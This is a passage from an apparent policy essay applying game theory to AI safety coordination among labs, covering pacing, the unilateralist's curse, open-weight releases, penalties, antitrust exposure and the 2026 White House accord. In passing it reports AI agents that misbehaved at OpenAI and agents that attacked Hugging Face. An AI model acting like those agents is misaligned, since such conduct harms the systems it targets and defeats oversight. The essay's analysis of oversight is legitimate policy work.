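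Even so, the estimates are far from the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needs to stop, but revised the figure to 85 after the second essay.

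#### The limit set by a lead

A leader's margin over its nearest rival also limits what it can directly achieve by delaying. Suppose that margin is three months. If the leader delays by six weeks, the first dangerous model arrives six weeks later. If it delays by a year, the model arrives only three months later, because the rival builds it first. Delaying beyond three months can still prevent accidents with the leader's own systems, but it gives the world no more time.

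Countries face the same limit. Amodei estimates, according to ABC News, that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, a slowdown of a year or two would use up the whole lead unless China also slowed or fell further behind. He wants to keep export controls on China partly for this reason. He also opposes a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

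Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. He and Amodei disagree about both how long it takes to make advanced AI safe and how rivals would react. A country can largely manage alone if the work takes one year, but if it takes ten, that country's restraint matters mainly for its effect on the others.

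#### Whether rivals follow

A small delay can achieve a lot if other developers copy it. Amodei describes using hiring to encourage other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices. When a recruit joins because of one of these practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

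Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that applicants may praise a practice because they think it will get them hired, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic leads by building more capable models, so rivals copy its speed as well as its precautions, which does more harm than good if the precautions are inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can also lead by example from second place, though he thinks its example would have less influence.

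OpenAI paused training within two weeks of Amodei's first essay, which is consistent with restraint spreading from one developer to another. But OpenAI had also just disclosed misbehaviour by its own agents, which would have been reason enough to pause. Anthropic's November delay is a better test of whether restraint spreads, because Anthropic had no incident to respond to and its rivals now have a specific act to match. By early December it was too soon to tell whether any of them would.

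According to Lifland, the 14-day wait is also useful as practice, even if nobody copies it immediately. A developer that has tried a short wait will know more about how to keep to a long one and which researchers try to get around it.

### When everyone means well

A dangerous release can happen even when no developer would gain by harming the group. Suppose six labs all want to release a certain kind of model only if it is safe, and that it is in fact unsafe. Each lab tests it separately and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

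1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the problem that arises when several actors have the same aims and any one of them can take an action that produces the result for all. The action happens if the most optimistic actor favours it, even if everyone else correctly judges it to be harmful. In one of their examples, a sports team plans a surprise party for its coach, and a single player who thinks it better to tell the coach ends the surprise.

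The labs' interests converge here, so they need a way to correct one another's mistakes rather than penalties. If the six labs voted and released the model only with at least four votes in favour, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 26% to less than 0.01%. Giving every lab a veto would be safer still, but it would make wrongly blocking a safe model more likely. If each lab had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, the chance that at least one of them blocked it would be 26%.

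These figures assume that the labs make mistakes independently. But they use many of the same tests, so a flaw in one test could mislead all of them. If their errors were identical, the chance of a wrong release would be 5%, but voting wouldn't lower it. The risk also depends more on one unusually optimistic lab than on the average lab. If five labs each have a 1% chance of error and a sixth has a 20% chance, the chance of a wrong release is 24%, almost as high as with six labs at 5%.

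#### Raising the bar

A lab can also correct for the curse on its own. Suppose a release would do $1 billion more harm than good, and each lab's estimate of its value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of about $0.61 billion. Each lab then has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. To bring the group's chance of error down to 5%, each lab would have to reduce its own to 0.85%, which it can do by releasing only when it estimates a net benefit of at least $0.45 billion.

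This extra caution loses society almost nothing if the labs' errors are independent. If the release were really worth $1 billion to society, each lab would wrongly withhold it about 18% of the time, but the chance of all six doing so would be less than one in 20,000. A lab can therefore decline a borderline release, because if it has been too cautious, another will probably go ahead. For the same reason, if five capable rivals have tested such a model and kept it back, a sixth that favors release should suspect that it has made a mistake.

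Competition makes the curse worse. If each lab also expected to earn $0.3 billion at the others' expense by releasing, and weighed that gain equally against the harm, it would release a model even if it estimated the harm at up to $0.3 billion. Its chance of wrongly releasing the model would rise from 5% to about 12%, and the chance that at least one lab did so would rise from 26% to 55%. Sharing test results would then solve only part of the problem, because some labs would release the model knowing that it was harmful on balance.

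### Open weights

The curse matters most when nobody can undo the action, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

Suppose a model is 90% likely to be safe. If it is safe, releasing it benefits society by 10 units. If it is unsafe, a closed release does 5 units of harm, because the developer withdraws it quickly, while an open release does 60. Another month of testing would establish whether the model is safe, at a loss of 1 unit.

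| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release closed now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 |
| Release open now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 |
| Test for a month, then release if safe | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |

With the same evidence, it is best to release the closed model now and keep testing the open one. Developers of open models therefore have good reason to test for longer, even if their models are no more capable. They could also release a closed version first and publish the weights later if users found no serious fault.

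Permanence also increases the benefits of a good release. Researchers can study an open model for as long as they like, and customers can keep using it if the developer goes out of business or raises its prices. An executive at the software company Palantir told Mills that open models are one way to learn how to scale AI safely. If an open release of the safe model were worth 20 instead of 10, releasing it now would be worth 12, but waiting a month would be worth 17 because the developer could still publish the weights afterward.

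Withholding a model prevents little misuse once another developer has published an equally capable one with the same dangers, because criminals who already have that model gain little from a second. The first open release at each new level of capability therefore needs the most care. Several of the developers most likely to make such a release, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are Chinese, and a vote among American labs would not bind them.

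## Choosing an institution to fit the problem

A vote can solve the unilateralist's curse because the labs in that example all want the same result. It would not solve a prisoner's dilemma, since a developer could vote for thorough testing and then rush its own. Institutions cost money to run and can make mistakes, so it makes sense to start with the weakest one that would work, which the four-payoff test can usually identify.

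| Situation | Weakest institution that solves it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Information, if anything | What developers know about their own payoffs |
| Coordination | A convention or standards body | Which choice each expects the others to make |
| Assurance | Verification and conditional promises | How likely each thinks it is that the others take care |
| Volunteer | An agreed division of the work | Who expects to do the job |
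| Prisoner's dilemma | Penalties, payments or liability | The payoffs |
| Deadlock that harms outsiders | A rule from outside the industry | The payoffs, against the developers' wishes |

A developer that wants to protect its model from theft but doesn't know how thieves get in needs advice, and a fine wouldn't help. Developers choosing between two tool formats only need someone to pick one and publish it.

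### Credible information

In the assurance version of the testing example, R is 10, T is 8, S is 2 and P is 4, and a developer should test if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to test. Suppose it starts at 30%, and an outside inspector then reports that the rival is testing. The inspector recognises real testing 90% of the time, but a rushing developer fools the inspector 20% of the time. The chance that the rival is testing is now

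(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%.

The developer therefore tests, even without the threat of a fine. If rushing developers could fool the inspector 40% of the time, the result would be 49%, which is slightly too low. In the prisoner's dilemma, where T is 12, even a perfect inspector would change nothing, because a developer gains by rushing when it knows its rival is careful.

Developers in an assurance game can also make conditional promises. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the Anthropic Institute wrote that it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The institute added that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Without those terms, each developer can honestly believe that the condition has not been met.

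### Dividing the work and paying for it

The test for whether a model would help with biological weapons was a volunteer game. It cost 4 to build and was worth 10 to each developer, whoever built it. If two developers can't agree on who builds it, in one equilibrium each builds it with a probability of 60%. Both then build it 36% of the time, and neither does 16% of the time. With six developers in the same position, the chance that nobody builds it rises to a third.

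Naming one developer solves this without any enforcement. That developer gets 6 by building the test and nothing if it doesn't, as long as the others leave the job to it. The developers could take turns building later tests to share the cost more fairly.

A more expensive test needs pooled funding. If it costs 15, a developer that builds it alone loses 5, but two that split the cost each gain 2.5. A fund that returns the money unless both pay can ensure that neither developer is left with the whole bill or gets the test for free. This works less well in a large industry. If any two of ten developers could cover the cost, each would prefer that two others paid, and a compulsory levy or public money might be necessary.

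Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety work also advances capabilities, so sharing the results of jointly funded safety research may spread abilities with military uses. A fund may therefore have to publish its tests but share some of its methods only with a smaller group.

For weakest-link problems, covering every developer takes priority over making the standard stricter. Suppose six developers hold the same dangerous method. Five follow a security standard and each has a 1% chance of having the method stolen in a given year, while the sixth follows none and has a 30% chance. The chance of at least one theft that year is 33%. Halving the risk at the five careful developers would lower this only to 32%, but bringing the sixth up to their standard would lower it to 6%.

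### How large a penalty has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma about testing, a developer gains 2 by rushing whether its rival tests (12 instead of 10) or rushes (4 instead of 2), so the expected penalty must exceed 2. If the regulator catches a quarter of the developers that rush, the penalty F must satisfy

0.25F > 2, so F must exceed 8.

At a 5% chance of detection, it would have to exceed 40.

The gain from rushing needn't be the same against a careful rival as against one that also rushes. If S were 0 instead of 2, a developer would gain 4 by rushing against a rushing rival. An expected penalty of 3 would then give two careful developers a reason to stay careful (10 is better than 9), but it would not give two careless ones a reason to become careful (0 is worse than 1). The penalty would turn the dilemma into an assurance game. The regulator could raise the expected penalty above 4, or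 keep it at 3 and add an inspector who helps the developers trust each other.

Paying each careful developer a little more than 2 would have the same effect on their choices as a penalty. But someone has to fund the payments every time, whereas a penalty that deters everyone never has to be paid. Payments may still be useful for developers that a regulator has no power to punish, such as foreign ones.

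### Governments, markets and communities

De Neufville and Baum's primer on collective action sorts solutions into three types: governments, markets and self-organising communities. Each can change the payoffs, but they need different things to succeed.

#### Two laws compared

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, mostly improves the information available about AI developers. Its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. These provisions should make misconduct more likely to be detected, and the published reports may help rivals trust one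 another.

The law changes the payoffs much less. If one unit in the testing example is $10 million, a developer gains $20 million by rushing. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so rushing would become unprofitable only after more than 20 violations if the developer were certain to be caught, and more than 80 if the chance were a quarter. A bipartisan federal bill described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* would add licensed auditors but set the same penalty. Better auditing can't make up for so small a fine, because the expected fine for a violation can't exceed the fine itself. Damage to the developer's reputation after a public violation could add a good deal to the penalty, at least where customers care.

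The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that puts such a model on the European market. This suits a weakest-link problem better than a rule that covers only one country's developers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026.

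For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the expected penalty is $75 million, well above the $20 million gain. The maximum fine would make the expected penalty exceed the gain for any company with revenue above about $2.7 billion. But the Commission may impose far less than the maximum, and it would have to show that three days of testing broke a duty written in general terms. A voluntary code of practice spells out those duties. Most of the large American developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

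#### Liability and insurance

Liability can solve the dilemma without a regulator that knows how long a test should last. In the testing example, each rushed launch does 5 worth of harm to outsiders. If courts made developers pay for all of it, T would fall from 12 to 7 and P from 4 to −1. Testing would then be better by 3 whatever the rival did, which would remove the conflict. Any share above 40% would be enough, because the expected payment would then exceed the 2 a developer gains by rushing.

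A court can make a developer pay for an accident only if it can trace the accident to that developer and the developer has enough money. For the largest disasters, both conditions may fail. An insurer could act before an accident. If insurance were compulsory and a developer that rushed paid 3 more for it than one that tested, testing would again be the better choice in every case. But insurers would need to be able to tell the two apart, and they mostly can't yet.

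#### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations without government control or division into private property. In Törbel, a Swiss village, a rule from 1517 allowed a farmer to graze only as many cows on the common pasture as he could feed over the winter. A local official fined farmers who sent more, and he kept half of each fine. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight conditions that the lasting systems tended to share.

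| Condition | Do AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who belongs | Partly. Few companies train frontier models, but newcomers can join the race |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Partly. The same tests weigh more on a small developer |
| Those who live under the rules can help change them | Yes for the largest developers, much less for others |
| Monitors who are members or answer to them | Weakly. Much of the work happens on private servers |
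| Penalties that start small and grow | Hardly |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Not for disputes about safety |
| Outside authorities accept the members' right to make rules | Doubtful, because of antitrust law |
| In larger systems, several connected layers of organisation | Partly. National and industry bodies exist, with loose ties |

Developers have some advantages over Ostrom's farmers, because they are few and can afford inspectors. Their greatest disadvantages are that they can hide what they do and that a rival can enter from abroad. Both make it harder for a developer to keep a promise that others are breaking.

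Even a community that met all eight conditions might not serve the public. Törbel's farmers would have gone hungry if they had ruined the pasture, so rules that served them also protected the land. AI developers could govern themselves very well and still harm people who have no part in their agreement.

### When developers agree against the public

Developers could also use an agreement to raise prices or hold back better products. American antitrust law deters this by lowering R, the payoff for cooperating. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a joint pause could look like such an agreement.

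A safety motive may not protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the Sherman Act's basic policy, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

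The legal risk grows as an agreement becomes more effective. Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers then pause work on similar models:

- If each developer decides for itself, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still holds back another's product.
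- If the developers bind themselves to one another, a court may condemn the agreement without considering its purpose.

A prisoner's dilemma calls for verification and penalties for defecting, but these are also evidence of an agreement. The law therefore leaves most room for the weaker institutions that suit an assurance game.

Four consumers have already sued over the calls for a slowdown. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September 2026, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paid subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements rather than leaked documents. Amodei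 had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day a colleague of his confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers say this sequence proves that the companies knew the antitrust risk and went ahead.

The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They still have to prove that the developers agreed to slow down, and executives can publicly favour a slowdown without agreeing to one. But a successful plaintiff can collect three times the damage, so even a weak case can discourage cooperation. Suppose each unit in the testing example is $10 million, and a developer that joins a safety pact has a 10% chance of paying $600 million. The expected payment is $60 million, or 6 units, which reduces R from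 10 to 4, no better than if both developers rush.

#### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to remove some of this risk. Senator Adam Schiff's office's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) presents it mainly as a defence against distillation, in which a foreign rival trains its own model on an American model's answers. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes a good deal further. It would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law:

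1. Companies could exchange information and assistance about certain AI security risks.
2. They could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce those risks, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice of the danger and the planned restriction.

The risks include theft by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to any of these. A company that claimed the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its action served another purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall.

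These safeguards are real, but the rules for joint delays have gaps. The companies must give notice, but they don't need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or limit on how long a delay can last. The notices would stay secret, so customers might never learn what the companies had agreed to. A clause that rules out price fixing and dividing up markets applies only to the exchange of information. Companies that used a delay to raise prices would probably fail the test of purpose, but somebody would have to find out and take them to court. Extending that clause to delays, adding an end date and publishing each notice once the danger had passed would fix much of this.

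The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026), and a companion bill is in the House. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should create any exemption.

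#### Is an exemption necessary?

Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought Congress should not write a special antitrust rule for AI safety collaboration. Several considered the rule of reason flexible enough for genuine safety work, perhaps with guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law. One recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another warned that new technology might make Congress's rule obsolete. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives its view of a planned collaboration, and ProMarket recommends this for AI security coalitions.

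FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI developers that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360 also reported that in October the Trump administration called the developers' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging".

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the best reply. Guidance from federal agencies doesn't bind private plaintiffs or protect companies from state-law claims, and a review letter can take months. In 2014, the two agencies announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption the next year. The head of the Frontier Model Forum has testified that antitrust concerns have kept its members from discussing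 how to counter distillation. The article's writers helped develop the proposal behind the bill, so they are not neutral, but *Buist* supports their point about private plaintiffs.

The cybersecurity precedent supports the first half of the bill better than the second, which exempts joint delays. Telling a competitor about an attack leaves both companies free to sell what they like, whereas a joint delay restricts what customers can buy. The case for exempting delays has to rest on examples such as a longer government review. If several companies would like to give officials 90 days with a new model instead of 30, each may hold back for fear of losing customers to the others. They could agree to delay together, but business review letters and the rule of reason are least reassuring for such agreements. One of the Chamber's experts argued that the engineers' case may forbid agencies from weighing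 safety against lost competition.

One way to judge a proposed delay is to ask whether the developers would want it even if there were no danger. Suppose a joint three-month delay costs them $150 million in postponed sales. If weaker competition also lets them avoid $200 million in discounts, they gain $50 million even if the model is safe. If it saves them only $50 million, they lose $100 million, and their willingness to accept the delay is some evidence that they believe the danger is real.

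A government that ordered the delay itself would avoid most of the legal problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. It would also take the decision away from companies that might profit from it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate in September for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. An exemption that lets companies share warnings may still be useful in the meantime, since warnings can't wait for a new regulator.

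### The case against intervening

Regulators often know less than the companies they regulate. An auditor may punish careful developers by mistake, which weakens the incentive to be careful. If the auditor catches 25% of the developers that rush but also wrongly accuses 5% of those that test, the penalty in the dilemma must satisfy

(0.25 − 0.05)F > 2, so F must exceed 10 instead of 8.

At a penalty of 10, careful developers would each pay 0.5 on average despite having done nothing wrong. If the auditor accused careful and careless developers equally often, no penalty would encourage care. Simple rules avoid some of these errors but create others. California and the EU identify powerful models partly by whether the computing power used in training exceeds a threshold. Computing power is easy to measure, but a developer that finds a more efficient method can build an equally dangerous model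 below the threshold.

Regulators can also come to serve the companies they regulate, a problem known as capture. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that the American government was persuaded to let industry expertise lead its approach to AI. Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* reports that in July 2026 the two companies were lobbying to make sure that Meta and SpaceXAI would also have to comply with government rules. That could be an attempt to burden competitors that are behind. But a weakest-link problem requires rules that cover every developer, so the lobbying alone doesn't show that the rules would be bad.

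Rules also delay or prevent products that would have helped people, and those losses are hard to see because nobody can identify the people who would have used a product that never appeared. Barnett (2026) similarly argues in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy* that antitrust enforcers find market failures too readily and overlook the benefits of digital markets. By contrast, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* contends that a few entrenched companies control the underlying technology, and that rules set in advance are likely to work better than lawsuits afterwards.

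Whether to intervene depends partly on how sure the regulator is that the developers are in a dilemma. In the original dilemma, society loses 22 when both developers rush. Suppose a rule that makes them test costs 6 in paperwork and delayed products, and achieves nothing if they would have tested anyway. The rule is worthwhile if the chance that they are in a dilemma is above 6/22, or 27%. If the rule costs 15, the chance must be above 68%. If each rushed launch costs outsiders 50 instead of 5, society loses 112, and the rule that costs 15 is worthwhile if the chance is above 13%.

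The objections are therefore strongest for everyday faults, which customers and courts already punish, and weaker for disasters that would mostly hurt outsiders. But regulators have the least evidence about disasters, because few or none have happened. Requiring developers to report incidents and admit auditors is a reasonable start, since this is a small burden and improves estimates of the risk. However, a regulator that waits for certainty may leave developers in a dilemma for years.

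## Checking whether the institution works

An institution can suit its problem on paper and still change nothing, as when the fine for rushing a test is a twentieth of what the developer gains by rushing. Five questions catch most failures of this kind:

1. Does it bind the action that causes the harm?
2. Does it cover every actor who matters?
3. Can anyone see a breach?
4. Does a breach cost more than it gains?
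5. Do members offset it by taking more risk elsewhere?

It saves work to ask them in this order, since the size of a fine hardly matters if the rule is about the wrong action. Several fairly good answers can also add up to a poor result. Suppose a rule binds the actions behind 60% of the harm and covers the developers responsible for 80% of that. They comply three quarters of the time, and extra risks elsewhere cancel a quarter of the benefit. The rule then removes

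0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 27%

of the harm. For a weakest-link problem even this is too hopeful, because a single developer outside the rule can cause the whole loss.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the one-page text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

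According to Gan, each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An internal team will make sure these controls work, an independent outsider will audit them, and an independent board committee will oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

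The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines that it had agreed with the companies. Stan lists them.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
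| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent board members to check compliance |

#### Does it bind the right action?

The accord partly constrains the actions that cause harm. Better monitoring could catch agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, if it applies during testing as well as after release. It could also reveal that a model helps people build weapons. But the accord doesn't limit how fast a company develops its models or how soon it releases them. Amodei, one of the signers, had called for a slower pace earlier that month. At the White House, he said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

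#### Does it cover everyone?

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Both build their own models and rent computing power to other developers. No Chinese developer signed either. The accord includes the companies with the strongest American models, so its coverage is fairly good for harms that add up across developers, but much worse for harms that any one capable developer can cause.

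#### Can anyone see a breach?

By New Year's Day it should be easy to find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor was any good. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish what they find. The minimum standards due in January are also internal, so a company could set low standards and truthfully report that it had met them. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) makes this complaint about the whole accord, arguing that it leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

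#### Does a breach cost more than it gains?

The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it. The task force that now oversees it, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, negotiated the deadlines but can't fine a company for missing one. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies already take some of the promised steps or had promised them before. Those steps will take little extra effort, so full compliance in January would be weak evidence of how the companies will behave when a promise becomes hard to keep.

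The law may provide a penalty that the accord doesn't mention. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* argued that an earlier set of public promises would generate documents useful to the commission. The same reasoning applies to a company that announces an audit and doesn't carry it out. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force. But the commission can normally fine a company only for breaking a rule or an earlier order, so a first false promise would probably bring little more than an order to stop.

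### How racing labs respond to audits

Gan analyzes the accord using his model of three racing labs, focusing on offsetting. He argues that audits without a limit on speed will not slow the race, because each lab still chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research and still gains as much by arriving early.

But audits might make labs do more safety work, so Gan calculates what would happen if somebody imposed a larger safety share on every lab and let the labs choose their speed.

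| Computing power for safety | Racing labs' share for capability research | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

More safety research makes speed less dangerous, so the labs speed up capability research. If they had kept it at 50% while spending 25% on safety, the chance of catastrophe would be about 46% under Gan's formulas. Speeding up raises it to 53.6%, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement. If audits made safety research more productive instead of increasing the amount of it, speeding up would cancel between 26% and 34% of the gain.

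Audits can still be useful. Cutting the risk by 21 percentage points would be a large achievement, even if the labs raced faster than before. But that reduction would take five times as much safety work, which the accord doesn't require, while a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 5.8% with no extra safety work. The accord says that turning its four layers into law may make sense over time. This would make them harder to ignore but still wouldn't limit how fast each lab goes.

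In the last row of the table, the racing labs spend 25% of their computing power on safety and 75% on research, which leaves none for customers. They can do this because in the model they earn nothing from customers until the takeoff period is over. Real companies need revenue from customers during that period, so they would probably speed up less than Gan's labs do, and the audits would achieve somewhat more.

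### What would make the accord do better

The most useful change would be to let an auditor hold a model back. A company could not use a new model for research, or start training the next one, until the auditor had confirmed that its controls worked. Development could then go no faster than safety work, and a lab that neglected that work would lose time. This would in effect be the speed limit that Gan finds missing. The arrangement would need agreed tests and a rule to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

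Auditors could also report how capable each company's unreleased models are. If rivals knew that a company had no hidden lead, they could more easily keep to a slower pace, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. These reports would not help in a true prisoner's dilemma. The companies would also have to share the information without giving away trade secrets or breaking antitrust law.

If business customers and insurers acted on the published results, companies might compete less to arrive first and more to pass the audit. In Gan's model, halving how much early arrival counts lowers the risk slightly more than spending five times as much on safety. Customers would have to follow the results very closely to have that effect, and most would care more about everyday faults than about catastrophe.

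Whatever form the accord takes, the best sign that it works would be a company making an expensive decision because of an audit, such as postponing, restricting or retraining a model. If auditors examine a dozen models in 2027 and no company does any of these as a result, then either the companies were already careful enough or the audits don't constrain them. The companies' earlier record gives some reason to suspect the latter.

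### How companies kept earlier promises

The accord resembles promises that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to agree to test their systems for security risks, internally and externally, and to publicly report what the systems could do. Fifteen companies had joined by the end of that year, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* welcomed the promises but found them vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines.

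*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit only for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero.

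In that last result, a zero may reflect silence more often than negligence, because a developer has a strong reason of its own to protect its weights but also a reason not to describe its defences to thieves. The scores measure how much of its conduct a company has let outsiders see, so they are good evidence of whether anyone could detect a breach but weaker evidence of how many breaches occurred.

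The promises made in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check, because each company agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Eight signers had still not published one by the end of 2025. They included all three Chinese signers (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), as well as IBM, Samsung and the French developer Mistral. None of the eight faced a formal penalty.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the highest-scoring company could improve considerably by borrowing from other frameworks. Most of the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear point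 at which development would stop. The standard is demanding because it comes from industries with decades of accident data. A company's actual practice may also be better or worse than its framework.

A case from 2025 shows that a possible breach can be visible and still carry no penalty. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published a short account of the safety tests about three weeks later. In August, sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and the dispute had no obvious effect on its sales.

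The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, the newest broad assessment, fits the same pattern of fuller documents and weak constraints. Together, these studies suggest that companies usually produce the documents and teams they promise, particularly when the promise has a deadline, but are much less reliable about promises that would constrain them. Nearly all of the accord's deadlines are for documents or teams.

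### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two older industries tried to police themselves after disasters, with very different results.

#### Inspection with consequences

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Operators at a similar plant in Ohio had faced the same fault and made a similar mistake eighteen months earlier, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. By the end of the year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another and share such warnings.

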